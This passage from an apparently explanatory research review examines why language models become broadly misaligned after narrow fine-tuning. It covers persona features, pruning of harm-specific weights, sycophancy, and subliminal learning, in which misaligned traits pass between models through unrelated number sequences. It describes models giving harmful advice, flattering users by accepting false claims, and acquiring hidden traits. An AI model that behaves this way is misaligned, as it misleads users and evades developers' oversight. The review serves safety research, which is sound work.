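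Even so, the result doesn't show that spillover caused the misalignment. The filter removed examples that already activated toxic directions, and training on such examples could strengthen those directions without any overlap between features. To isolate spillover, researchers would need examples that activate features close to a toxic feature but not the toxic feature itself.

### Persona features

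Wang and colleagues attribute the spread to the characters a model learns to imitate. Pretraining text contains many kinds of speakers, including villains, swindlers and people who give bad advice as a joke. A persona feature is a direction that represents such a character. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens this direction because doing so makes bad advice more probable, which lowers the loss. The model then also responds more like that character on other subjects.

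A persona feature resembles a pleiotropic gene because it affects several behaviours. In Sober's terms, there is selection for the persona because it affects the training answers, and selection of its other effects as byproducts. Under gradient spillover, by contrast, the harmful feature need not help with the training task.

To find the relevant features, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They compared the latents' average activity on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning on incorrect advice, and kept the 1,000 that had increased most. They then steered the model with each of these by adding a multiple of the latent's direction to the activations while the model wrote, and kept the ten latents that controlled misalignment most strongly.

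The most effective latent was active mainly on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and on prompts that ask a model to play such a character to evade its rules. Wang and colleagues call it the toxic persona. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several other latents concerned sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

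The steering result is stronger evidence than a measured cosine, because the researchers intervened on the feature and the behaviour changed. But steering shows only what the feature can do once it is active. It cannot show why fine-tuning strengthened the feature, because gradient spillover could also have activated it.

Vetter and colleagues tested whether any strong disturbance has this effect by steering three open models with randomly chosen latents, 50 per model. They drew these from the 200 latents that fine-tuning had changed most, the same pool from which they had selected some as relevant to misalignment. The random latents produced coherent misaligned answers at average rates of 0.2% or less, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the selected ones. Only about 20% of the selected latents induced misalignment at all, but the most effective one, in Gemma 3 27B, raised the rate to 62%. Fine-tuning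 had raised it to at most 35% in that model.

The increase in a latent's activity after fine-tuning did not predict how well steering with that latent worked, so large changes in activity are a poor guide to which latents cause the behaviour.

More than one persona is needed to explain the results. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, steering with the toxic persona made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase its factual errors, whereas steering with the sarcasm latents could produce factual errors. Different training sets also produced different mixtures of bad behaviour, none of which matched any one latent. The fine-tuned models probably combined several of these features.

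Results from reinforcement learning also suggest that the features were present before fine-tuning and that the training made them more active. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers, for incorrect answers, and this too produced emergent misalignment. A reward carries much less information than a full set of example answers, so it seems unlikely to have built a new character from nothing. Some of the resulting models referred to a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

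Second, the change was easy to reverse. The GPT-4o model fine-tuned on insecure code returned to 0.1% misaligned answers after 35 steps of training on secure code, and to 0.5% after 35 steps on correct health advice. If fine-tuning had erased the model's earlier good behaviour, health advice would probably have restored much less of it. This counts against forgetting as the main explanation in GPT-4o, although models can sometimes relearn forgotten material quickly.

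The toxic persona feature also became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while misaligned answers first appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. The early increases in activity may have been too small to change the answers, or the evaluation may have missed rare misaligned ones.

### Where the personas come from

If fine-tuning strengthens existing features, the model presumably learned them from its pretraining text. Vetter and colleagues looked for that text. The developers of the four models they studied have not published their pretraining data, so Vetter and colleagues used one million web documents from an open collection instead. They ranked the documents by how strongly each activated 23 latents that had caused misalignment when used for steering.

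The documents that most strongly activated the latents often described fictional villains, domination or manipulation, and many came from fan pages about fictional characters. Others were blog posts and opinion pieces on political or moral subjects. The sarcasm latents responded to a mocking tone across many topics, so filtering pretraining text by subject would miss much of the text that activates them.

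The model did not necessarily learn a feature from the documents that activate it. To test for a causal connection, Vetter and colleagues would have had to add such documents to pretraining or remove them, which they did not have the resources to do. They did find that fine-tuning the models on the top 1,000 documents for a latent increased that latent's activity in 21 of 23 cases.

But training on the documents did not reliably make the models misaligned. The researchers selected documents for three latents, paired each with a fitting user request and cleaned up the formatting while keeping the original content and tone. After training on these pairs, the highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. When the training data instead consisted of new requests and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote, inspired by the same documents, the rate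 reached 10.4%, with less than 10% of answers incoherent.

Part of this effect came from the synthetic format, but the subject matter also clearly made a difference. In Gemma 3 27B, synthetic pairs based on random documents produced misaligned answers 4.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% for pairs based on the selected documents. Synthetic pairs chosen with a latent from one Gemma model also made the other misaligned.

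These results rule out the simplest version of the persona account, in which strengthening the feature is enough to make harmful behaviour spread. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may instead attach an existing persona to the assistant's role. A model trained on harmful replies to users' questions learns that the assistant behaves like a villain, whereas documents about villains teach it to describe or imitate them. This would also explain the result of Betley and colleagues' educational control, because an assistant that provides insecure code for a class is not playing a villain.

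It is uncertain whether fine-tuning on human-written text can cause emergent misalignment. Vetter and colleagues state that, to their knowledge, nobody had shown this. Zhang and colleagues report a possible exception. They fine-tuned Qwen models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Both sets caused broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more.

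The disagreement may be partly about measurement, since Vetter and colleagues counted only coherent, clearly misaligned answers, while Zhang and colleagues mostly studied average scores. The effect of the upvoted answers is hard to attribute to a malicious persona. Forgetting is a more natural explanation, as it is for secure code in Gemma-2 2B.

### Predicting misalignment before fine-tuning

A model with emergent misalignment may answer one question harmfully and another well. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. They recorded the activations for each question and measured how strongly these pointed along 150 random directions. They then fitted a simple statistical model to predict the harmlessness score after fine-tuning from these measurements.

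The predictions explained about 20% to 50% of the variation between questions. Their typical error on the 100-point scale was 3 to 7.5 points lower than the error from always guessing the average, according to Zhang and colleagues' conference slides.

Some of this success may have little to do with the mechanism. The activations encode the subject of a question, and questions about drugs or weapons are easier to answer harmfully than questions about spelling. Comparing these predictions with ones based on the subject alone would show how much the activations add. Zhang and colleagues also note that the model's starting state cannot explain everything, because the questions on which the same model misbehaved changed with the training data.

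Their other experiment bears more directly on the mechanism. Gradient spillover requires the activations of new prompts to overlap with those of the training prompts, and they measured this overlap in the model before fine-tuning. The more a question's activations overlapped with those of the training prompts, the more similarly the question and the training prompts changed after fine-tuning. The overlap accounted for about 84% of the variation in this similarity at the middle layer, compared with about 3% for an overlap with random directions, but only 26% at the last layer.

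The high figure comes from activations at the last token of each prompt, and averaging over all tokens reduced it to 25%. The experiments covered only three combinations of model, training data and questions, and all the models were Qwen models. Still, we would expect this result if a gradient step has more effect on prompts that the network represents similarly to the training examples.

According to the conference abstract of *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, this overlap could explain the alignment scores of individual questions. The experiment just described supports a weaker claim, that the overlap predicts which direction a question's activations move. Those activations can move in the same direction as the training prompts' activations without the answer becoming harmful.

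### Telling the explanations apart

Gradient spillover and persona features are partly compatible explanations. Spillover describes how training that changes one feature also changes another, and that second feature could be a persona. The explanations differ on whether the harmful feature helps the model fit the training data, so the best way to test them is to check whether it does.

Researchers could suppress the persona feature while fine-tuning on insecure code. If the persona helps the model produce such code, learning should slow or depend on some other feature. If the persona rises only through spillover, suppressing it should hardly affect learning, provided the intervention leaves the insecure-code feature intact. Misalignment could fall in both cases, so researchers would also have to measure training loss.

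The accounts also disagree about whether the user's intent matters. Simple spillover depends on what the training strengthens, so the same insecure code should cause the same misalignment whether or not the user asked for it. The persona account predicts less misalignment when the user asked, as Betley and colleagues found with requests made for educational purposes. But a request for flawed code already makes the model more likely to produce it, so the model's error is smaller and training changes it less. A fairer test would train both models until the total change towards insecure code was the same. If the model trained with educational requests still behaved well, that would be strong evidence against simple spillover.

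To test the effect of geometry, researchers could train small models that represent the features for insecure code and harmful speech equally well but differ in the angle between them, then fine-tune all the models on the same code. The spillover account predicts that misalignment will rise with the cosine of that angle. The persona account predicts no such pattern if the persona is equally useful for the task in every model.

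Comparing models from different families is less decisive. Accidental overlaps should differ between models, so spillover through them should strengthen different features in each. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning strengthened latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play in all four of their models, which makes purely accidental overlap an unlikely explanation. The overlap could still come from the pretraining data, because models trained on similar text may learn similar arrangements of features.

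Current evidence better supports the persona-feature account, because changing persona features changes the behaviour and because the account can explain why the user's stated purpose matters. The evidence for spillover between distinct features is weaker, but prompt overlap seems to influence where the effects of fine-tuning appear. Neither account explains why training on secure code or highly rated chemistry answers would cause misalignment, so some of what researchers measure as emergent misalignment probably has another cause.

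## Which weights harmful behaviours share

Features and personas are patterns in a network's activations, but training changes the weights. Researchers can test whether several harmful behaviours depend on the same weights by setting chosen weights to zero (pruning) and measuring which behaviours weaken, much as geneticists disable a gene to study it.

Engineers first used pruning to make networks smaller. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) reviews later studies that scored weights on both safety-related and ordinary text to find the few that refusals depend on. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Boyi Wei and colleagues traced safety behaviour to under 3% of a model's weights in 2024. This paper looks instead for the weights a model needs to write harmful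 responses.

### How the pruning works

Orgad and colleagues gave each weight a score, averaged over a set of harmful requests and responses:

score = weight × (change in loss per unit change in the weight)

A higher loss means the model is less likely to write the harmful response. Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by about minus the score. For example, if a weight is 0.5 and the loss falls by 0.2 for each unit the weight increases, the score is −0.1, and setting the weight to zero raises the loss by about 0.1. The weights with the most negative scores therefore contribute most to harmful responses.

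Many of these weights also matter for harmless text. To protect ordinary skills, the researchers scored the weights again on 412 everyday instructions and answers, this time ignoring the sign, and exempted those with the largest scores. They then pruned the remaining weights on the harmful list.

The main tests used three open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 14- and 32-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. Pruning removed about 0.0005% of the weights, or about 40,000 in a model with 8 billion. Llama's harmful list had covered 0.004% of its weights before the exemptions, so the exemptions probably removed most of it. This is unsurprising, since a harmful answer needs grammar and vocabulary like any other. The method can only find weights that harmful responses don't share with ordinary ones. The tests were needed to establish whether such weights exist and how much depends on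 them.

### Harm and ordinary skill

A classifier scored each response from 0 to 1 for willingness to help with the harmful request and for how specific and relevant the information was. A model that refuses gets a low score even if it could have written a harmful response, so the researchers also tested the models with their refusals disabled. In those tests, pruning reduced harmfulness by 82% in Llama, 95% in the smaller Qwen model and 91% in the larger one, and accuracy on trivia questions fell by no more than five percentage points.

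Pruning random weights of similar size from the same parts of the network changed neither harmfulness nor general skill. Pruning the next weights on the harmful list reduced harmfulness, but by less. The effect therefore depends on which weights the researchers remove. The pruned models were still visibly damaged, often answering harmful requests with repetitive nonsense.

Orgad and colleagues tested whether different harms share weights by pruning weights selected using one kind of harm and evaluating the pruned model on another. They first removed training examples that involved both, such as requests for malware that steals personal data. Pruning the weights selected using malware also reduced hate speech, instructions for physical harm and adult content, and the other kinds of harm gave similar results. The weights selected for different harms consistently overlapped, but they barely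 overlapped with those selected for trivia questions. The exemptions may explain part of this difference, because they remove widely used weights before the comparison.

Orgad and colleagues then tried to remove factual knowledge in the same way, using 1,000 trivia questions. This time, harmfulness fell roughly in proportion to factual accuracy. They conclude that separability is a property of harmful responses rather than a result their method would produce for any ability.

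The control is weaker than it looks, because the classifier gives higher scores to responses with specific information. A model that has lost factual knowledge would therefore score lower for harmfulness even if the two abilities used separate weights. This would resemble vertical pleiotropy, where one effect causes another. The control also covers only factual recall, and Orgad and colleagues accept that other skills might be separable.

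Pruning left much of the models' understanding of harm in place. The average score for explaining why a request was harmful fell from 4.6 to 4.2 out of 5 for Llama, and from 5.0 to 3.9 for the smaller Qwen model. Llama still identified harmful requests, but it also labelled 32% of harmless ones as harmful, up from 2% before pruning.

### When the separation appears

Safety training seems to make harmful responses easier to separate from other abilities. With refusals bypassed and the same limit on lost trivia accuracy, pruning reduced harmfulness by 48% in the pretrained version of Llama and by 92% in the safety-trained version. In the 14-billion-weight Qwen model, the reductions were 94% for the pretrained version and 96% for the safety-trained one. The pretrained Qwen models already refused some requests, so Orgad and colleagues suspect that the models' pretraining text contained examples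 of refusals.

The developers of OLMo-3-7B published versions from successive stages of training, so the effect of pruning can be compared across stages. The table shows the largest reduction in harmfulness that pruning achieved within the five-point limit. Orgad and colleagues also ran tests with the refusal mechanism disabled, but only on the last three versions.

| Latest stage of training | Refusals bypassed | Refusal mechanism also disabled |
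|---|---:|---:|
| Pretraining | 37% | Not tested |
| Midtraining | 46% | Not tested |
| Training on long texts | 70% | Not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82% | 39% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 98% | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 73% |

After supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers, pruning worked largely by making the model refuse more often. Refusals rose from 46% to 96% of responses, and much of the benefit disappeared when the researchers disabled them. Pruning greatly weakened the model's ability to write harmful responses only from the direct preference optimisation (DPO) stage onwards.

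DPO may not be the cause, because each stage also added new data and further training. Model size also matters. In the Qwen family, the researchers could not separate harmful responses from other abilities in a model with 1.5 billion weights, and in one with 7 billion they could do so only by making the model significantly less capable.

The results fit the idea that training separates two behaviours when it has to change one without the other. Safety training is meant to stop a model from giving harmful answers while preserving its useful ones, which creates pressure to separate them. A disposition that safety training never addressed would not have been under this pressure, so we can't assume that it would be equally separable.

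### Pruning before narrow fine-tuning

Orgad and colleagues also asked whether emergent misalignment depends on shared weights. They used three datasets of 6,000 examples each, covering bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports.

They fine-tuned a copy of the model on 5,000 examples and had it answer the remaining 1,000 prompts. They scored the weights on these answers, exempted those needed for ordinary tasks, and pruned the rest of the list from the original model, which had not yet learned any of the bad advice. Then they fine-tuned the pruned model on the same 5,000 examples.

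The researchers measured the spread by asking eight open-ended questions and counting only coherent, misaligned answers on subjects outside the fine-tuning data. For example, if a model trained on risky financial advice recommended a reckless investment, that answer would not count. Pruning reduced the spread in all three models and for all three datasets. Pruning weights selected using one dataset often reduced the spread from another, while pruning random weights did not.

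The models evidently did not need the pruned weights to learn the narrow behaviour, though those weights did affect how far it spread. To test whether bad advice spread less in pruned models only because they had learned less of it, the researchers returned to the 1,000 prompts they had used to choose the weights and had another model rate how strongly each answer showed the trained behaviour. The original models scored at most 0.54 out of 10. After fine-tuning, the pruned and unpruned models both scored high, with very small differences between them.

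Pruning based on the extreme-sports data made the smaller Qwen model significantly worse at coding. The researchers also chose the pruning settings that gave the least misalignment after fine-tuning on the same dataset, so the same-dataset results may look slightly better than they should. The results on transfer between datasets are less open to this objection.

Pruning the weights for harmful responses reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and by much less than pruning the weights for emergent misalignment did. In an earlier version of the paper, Orgad and colleagues had argued that emergent misalignment happens because harmful responses depend on a small shared set of weights. The later comparison suggests that the two behaviours depend on different sets, though it is not perfectly even. The settings for emergent misalignment usually allowed more weights to be pruned, but for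 Llama the settings were identical on two of the three datasets.

A difference between the two sets would fit what Betley and colleagues found earlier, that models trained to comply with harmful requests did not become misaligned in the way their insecure-code models did. Helping a user who asks for something harmful is a different behaviour from volunteering bad advice to a user who doesn't, though both are harmful.

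Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, found further evidence of sharing between narrow datasets. They fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on the same three kinds of bad advice and ranked 368 attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in a text. They scored each head by placing its output in the original model and measuring how far this moved the model's activations in a direction associated with misaligned answers. Three heads were in the top five for all three fine-tuned models. Three random lists of five would share even one head less than once in a thousand tries, although the scoring may have favoured heads just before the layer where the researchers measured the effect.

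When Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model, misaligned answers fell from 39% to 23% for medical advice, from 51% to 13% for finance and from 42% to 11% for sports. Replacing random heads in the same layers had less effect in every case. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

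They also tried the reverse, placing the five heads' outputs in the original model. This produced about 22% of the full shift in activations for medical advice, 48% for finance and 52% for sports. The heads matter for the misalignment but account for only part of the change from fine-tuning. Similarly, if pruning some weights prevents a behaviour, the behaviour depends on them, but changing them may not be enough to produce it. Training only the weights that Orgad and colleagues pruned would show whether those weights can produce the spread by themselves.

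*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a different result for a small group of activation directions associated with a persona. When the researchers removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the model gave no misaligned answers, but it also failed to learn the narrow task, scoring zero compared with 0.90 without the intervention. When they instead stopped the weights from changing along the same directions, the model scored 0.82 on the task, but 26.6% of its answers were misaligned, almost the same as the 26.7% without the restriction.

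The failure to learn the narrow task fits the persona account, but Orgad and colleagues' pruned models did learn their narrow task. They may have learned it another way, or the pruned weights may carry the behaviour to new subjects without being necessary for the persona. Measuring persona features in the pruned models would help decide between these explanations.

### Safety and skill along the same directions

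Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, were more pessimistic about separating safety from skill. They studied five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 billion to 7 billion weights. They looked for a subspace rather than individual weights. A subspace is all the changes one can make by combining a few chosen directions.

In one study, researchers took the difference between a model's weights before and after safety training and found the directions in which the weights had changed most. They then fine-tuned the safety-trained model on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful examples, and kept only the part of each change that lay along those directions. This preserved the effects of both kinds of fine-tuning better than keeping random directions did. If the directions were specific to safety, they should have preserved the effects of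 the harmful training much better than those of the mathematics, but they did not. The directions seem to be ones in which any change has a large effect on behaviour.

Ponkshe and colleagues next trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples and removed the part of the change inside the subspace. Harmfulness and mathematical skill fell together. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness by about the same amount but reduced mathematical skill less.

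They also compared the main directions of the weight changes, since a different subspace might still have been specific to safety. The changes from training on mathematics and from training on harmful data overlapped more with each other than either did with the reverse of the change from safety training. Activations for harmful and harmless prompts also overlapped, sometimes more than activations for two sets of harmful prompts did.

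These results are more compatible with the pruning results than they seem. Two changes can point in almost the same direction and still differ in an important weight. Suppose two kinds of training each change 100 weights by one unit, in the same direction for 99 of them and in opposite directions for the last. The cosine between the two changes is 0.98, so they would look nearly identical if only their directions were compared. But if a harmful behaviour depends on the last weight, pruning that weight could remove the behaviour without affecting the rest.

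The studies also differed in their models and in what they examined. Most of Ponkshe and colleagues' models were in the size range where Orgad and colleagues found separation difficult or impossible. Ponkshe and colleagues derived their subspaces from everything that safety training had changed, whereas Orgad and colleagues selected weights for one behaviour and exempted those needed for others. The studies suggest that weight changes for safety and skill are mixed overall, although a few weights can be much more important to harmful behaviour than to ordinary skill.

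According to Orgad and colleagues, Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger (2026) found in *Steering language models with weight arithmetic* that the weight updates that cause emergent misalignment point along shared misaligned directions. This is consistent with the transfer between datasets in the pruning experiments. But updates could share a direction because they change thousands of weights slightly in the same way, so the result does not show that a small set of weights is responsible. It also does not show that the direction is separate from useful skills, which Ponkshe and colleagues tested.

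### From useful skill to harm

In the pruning experiments, different harmful responses share important weights, some of which matter little for ordinary skills. This resembles modular pleiotropy, in which a mutation mostly affects traits that work together. It counts against the simple explanation that improving a skill strengthens harmful behaviour because both use the same weights. Training a skill is less likely to change the weights specific to harm if the skill hardly depends on them.

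This argument has a gap, because a weight can have a low pruning score and still change a lot in training. The score multiplies the weight's value by its gradient, but a gradient step depends on the gradient alone. A weight of 0.001 with a gradient of 5 has a score of 0.005, while a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 has a score of 0.1. Pruning the first weight would matter much less, yet a gradient step would change it 25 times as much. Weights that currently do almost nothing could therefore become shared during capability training. The exemptions also came from everyday instructions, and reinforcement learning on mathematics or coding could produce quite different gradients. Researchers could test the route directly by measuring how capability training changes the harm-specific weights, then repeating the training with those weights fixed.

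The separation is also imperfect for harmless subjects close to ones that models learn to refuse. Orgad and colleagues asked legitimate questions about financial advice, an area where models refuse some requests, such as those about insider trading. Llama refused 2% of these questions before pruning for harmful responses and 70% after. The smaller Qwen model still answered nearly all of them after pruning, but began with an apology 73% of the time, which it had never done before. General benchmarks would miss these side effects.

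Sycophancy seems to share weights with a useful skill, accepting valid corrections. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, studied factual sycophancy, in which a model accepts a user's false claim that it would otherwise reject. They pruned a tiny set of weights that supported this behaviour in open models. Sycophancy fell and most other abilities remained, but the models also became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. The weights important for the two behaviours overlapped considerably.

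The same pattern appeared in commercial models without any pruning. In tests where a user suggested a different answer to a factual question, Claude Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When the suggestion came from a more credible source, the rates were 27% and 98%. For half of the questions, the model's initial answer was wrong and the suggestion was correct, so Opus 5 resisted useful corrections as well as wrong suggestions.

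Shapira and colleagues see sycophancy as a failure of a generally useful ability to revise answers in light of new information. If they are right, sycophancy is more likely than harmful responses to be a byproduct of capability training. Researchers could test this by rewarding a model for making better use of documents and search results, with no users' opinions in the training data, and then checking whether it accepts users' false claims more often than before.

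## Traits passed on through unrelated training data

In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from another model's output even though that output is unrelated to the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and published a journal version in *Nature* in 2026. Insecure code and bad advice are recognisably harmful, so a model trained on them could learn broader misbehaviour from their meaning. The meaning of the training data cannot explain subliminal learning, which makes it the cleanest test so far of whether shared parameters can carry a trait.

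### The number experiment

The experiment uses two copies of one model, a teacher and a student. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual steps:

1. The researchers give the teacher a trait, often through a system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation) such as "You love cats."
2. They ask the teacher to continue sequences of random three-digit numbers.
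3. They discard any answer that is badly formatted or contains anything besides numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune the student on the remaining answers, without the system prompt.
5. They ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and collected 2,000 answers from each version of the model. The original model chose the cat 3.1% of the time, and the student chose it 91.1% of the time. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference, chose it 2.9% of the time, so fine-tuning on numbers does not by itself create the preference.

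Misaligned behaviour can pass between models in the same way. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a student was trained on numbers written by a teacher with a misaligned system prompt, and 29.55% of the student's valid answers were then misaligned. Most other experiments use simpler traits. According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues say that favourite animals and trees are simplistic traits and that more complex ones need further research.

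The numbers could still contain a hidden reference to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues looked for one in two ways. They asked a language model to judge the data, and they placed the numbers in a model's prompt instead of training on them. Neither method identified the trait.

The experiment involves two side effects. The teacher's preference for cats slightly changes which numbers it writes, and learning to write those numbers gives the student the same preference. In Sober's terms, the student's training selects for the number patterns, and the student acquires the preference as a byproduct.

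### Why imitation pulls a student towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students that start from the same weights as their teacher. Suppose the teacher takes one small gradient step to lower some loss. If the student then takes a small enough step towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, it does not move away from the teacher as measured by that loss.

The result follows from first-order reasoning. The teacher's step changes its weights by

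t = −η₁ × ∇L

where η₁ is its learning rate. On some input b, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about ∇f(b) · t. If the student's loss is half the square of this difference, its own step, with learning rate η₂, is

s = η₂ × [∇f(b) · t] × ∇f(b)

To find how this step affects the teacher's loss, take the inner product of s with ∇L, which equals −t/η₁:

ΔL ≈ −(η₂/η₁) × [∇f(b) · t]²

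A square is never negative, so the student's score on the teacher's objective improves or stays the same. With several inputs or outputs, the contributions add up, and none lowers the score. The score stays the same if training did not change the teacher's output on b.

Suppose the teacher is the earlier two-weight model after its step on the input (1, 0), which moved its weights from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0) and raised its output for (0.6, 0.8) to 0.3. The student also starts from (0, 0), but it trains only on the input (0.6, 0.8), with the teacher's output of 0.3 as its target. One step with the same learning rate of 0.5 moves the student's weights to (0.09, 0.12). Its output for (1, 0) rises from 0 to 0.09, towards the correct answer of 1, even though it never trained on that input.

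If the student copies the teacher on (−0.6, 0.8) instead, the kernel between that input and (1, 0) is negative, and the teacher outputs −0.3. The student's weights move to (0.09, −0.12), and its output for (1, 0) again rises to 0.09. The kernel multiplies the effect once when the teacher learns and again when the student copies, so the two negative signs cancel.

This guarantee can fail if the student and teacher start from different weights. If the student starts from (0, 1), its output for (0.6, 0.8) is 0.8, and copying the teacher's 0.3 lowers its output for (1, 0) to −0.15, which is further from the correct answer. The student is mostly correcting a difference in starting weights, which is unrelated to what the teacher learned. Even so, a student this simple would reach the teacher's weights from any start if it copied the teacher's outputs on enough different inputs. A shared start makes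 each small step reliable, but the theorem does not rule out transfer without one.

The theorem covers only one step of the teacher's training, but real teachers take many. Li and colleagues extend the reasoning by splitting the student's change into a part that always helps and two others, one from the drift of the gradients during training and one from the teacher's other training examples. They only assume that these two parts are noise that averages out, although in their small network the student's steps did point weakly but persistently towards the teacher's objective.

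In many number experiments, the teacher has taken no gradient step, so its weights are identical to the student's and only its system prompt differs. The theorem does not directly apply to these cases. It fits better when researchers fine-tune the teacher to have the trait, which Cloud and colleagues also did, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026).

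### The image classifier

A small image classifier comes closer to meeting the theorem's conditions. Li and colleagues repeated an experiment by Cloud and colleagues on such a classifier, using a network with one hidden layer. The network has ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and additional "ghost" outputs with no assigned meaning. Both sets of outputs use the same hidden layer but have separate final weights.

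The teacher learns to recognise digits from labelled images, and its training does not use the ghost outputs. The student then learns to match the teacher's ghost outputs on images of random noise. Its training uses no images of digits, no labels and none of the teacher's digit outputs.

| Student | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---:|
| Same starting weights as the teacher | 75.16% |
| Same start, training only the hidden layer | 73.11% |
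| Same start, training only the ghost outputs' own weights | 8.37% |
| Different starting weights | 9.52% |
| No training | 8.37% |

Guessing would give about 10%. The third result was inevitable because the digit outputs do not depend on the ghost outputs' own weights. The hidden-layer result is more informative because it shows that changes to the shared weights are enough to produce nearly all of the transfer.

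The teacher's ghost outputs are a small example of a byproduct of capability training. They were not part of any loss, but they changed as the teacher learned to recognise digits, and they changed systematically enough that another network could learn the skill from them. A ghost output is not a disposition, however, and a change in it does not matter in itself.

Random noise also worked better than real images of digits. Li and colleagues think this is because noise activates a wider range of the network's features, which makes the student's updates more likely to overlap with what the teacher learned. They found a similar order in Qwen, where students chose the cat 90.8% of the time after training on the teacher's random numbers, 63.1% after random gibberish and 34.3% after answers to medical questions.

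### When teacher and student are different models

If subliminal learning depends on shared weights, it should weaken when the models differ. Tang, Anand and Paulo tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), using pairs of small language models from the Pythia and OLMo families. Some pairs had the same random weights before pretraining, some had seen the same text or the same order of text, and some shared none of these. They trained many students with different settings and counted those that preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did. The last column gives the typical rise in this preference among those successful students only.

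| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise, percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same initial weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 |
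| OLMo, different initial weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |

Transfer between different models was rarer and much weaker, but still more common than expected by chance. It occurred even between Pythia and OLMo, which have different designs. Transfer therefore does not require shared initial weights, although earlier failures to transfer traits between models had suggested that it did.

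These results are consistent with the theorem, which requires the student to start fine-tuning from the same weights as the teacher. Only the same-model pairs meet that condition. Changing only the order of the data cut the typical rise from 35.3 points to 6.0, probably because two Pythia models that start pretraining with the same weights end it with different ones.

The strongest transfer between Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text, so these transfer rates may not carry over to normal use. Swapping teacher and student could change the result considerably. Tang and colleagues found that the ability to pass on a preference and the ability to acquire one developed separately during Pythia's pretraining. A failed transfer may therefore reflect a weak teacher, an unresponsive student or both.

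### What carries the trait

One early explanation is that tokens interfere with each other in the model's final layer, so raising the score of a number may also raise the score of an animal. Amir Zur and colleagues called such pairs, including "owl" and "087", entangled tokens. Entanglement cannot be the whole explanation. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that Simon Schrodi and colleagues still found transfer after restricting training to tokens that were not entangled.

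Schrodi and colleagues traced most of the signal to a few divergence tokens, the places where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. Nief and colleagues report that leaving these tokens out of the training loss eliminates the effect. These findings show where the signal is in the data, but not how learning a number changes a preference.

Blank and colleagues propose that the student learns to shift its activations in one direction. They measured how the system prompt "You love cats" changed the teacher's average activations, and found that training on the teacher's numbers moved the student's activations in a similar direction. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the preference. When they added the direction to the original model without any system prompt, a student trained on the resulting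 numbers did pick up the preference. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of the trait.

Like a persona feature, this direction helps the student fit its training data and also changes other behaviour. Blank and colleagues could predict which traits would transfer by adding the direction to the original model. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, this did not create the preference, and neither did subliminal learning. The account would also explain weak transfer between models, since OLMo's directions made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

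It is unclear why a model's preference affects the numbers it writes. The connection could be meaningful. For example, a model that loves cats might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe think the connection is mostly accidental. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student, expecting the noise to drown out meaningful connections but create more accidental ones. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. This supports their view, although noise might also make a student easier to change for other reasons.

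Part of the signal is fairly simple. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the training answers with a random one, drawn in proportion to how often the teacher used it as the first number of an answer. This removed any pattern in their order, yet Pythia students kept 40–92% of the transfer and OLMo students kept 5–36%. Earlier researchers had found that shuffling the teacher's numbers removed most of the effect in larger chat models, so different models probably carry the signal in different ways.

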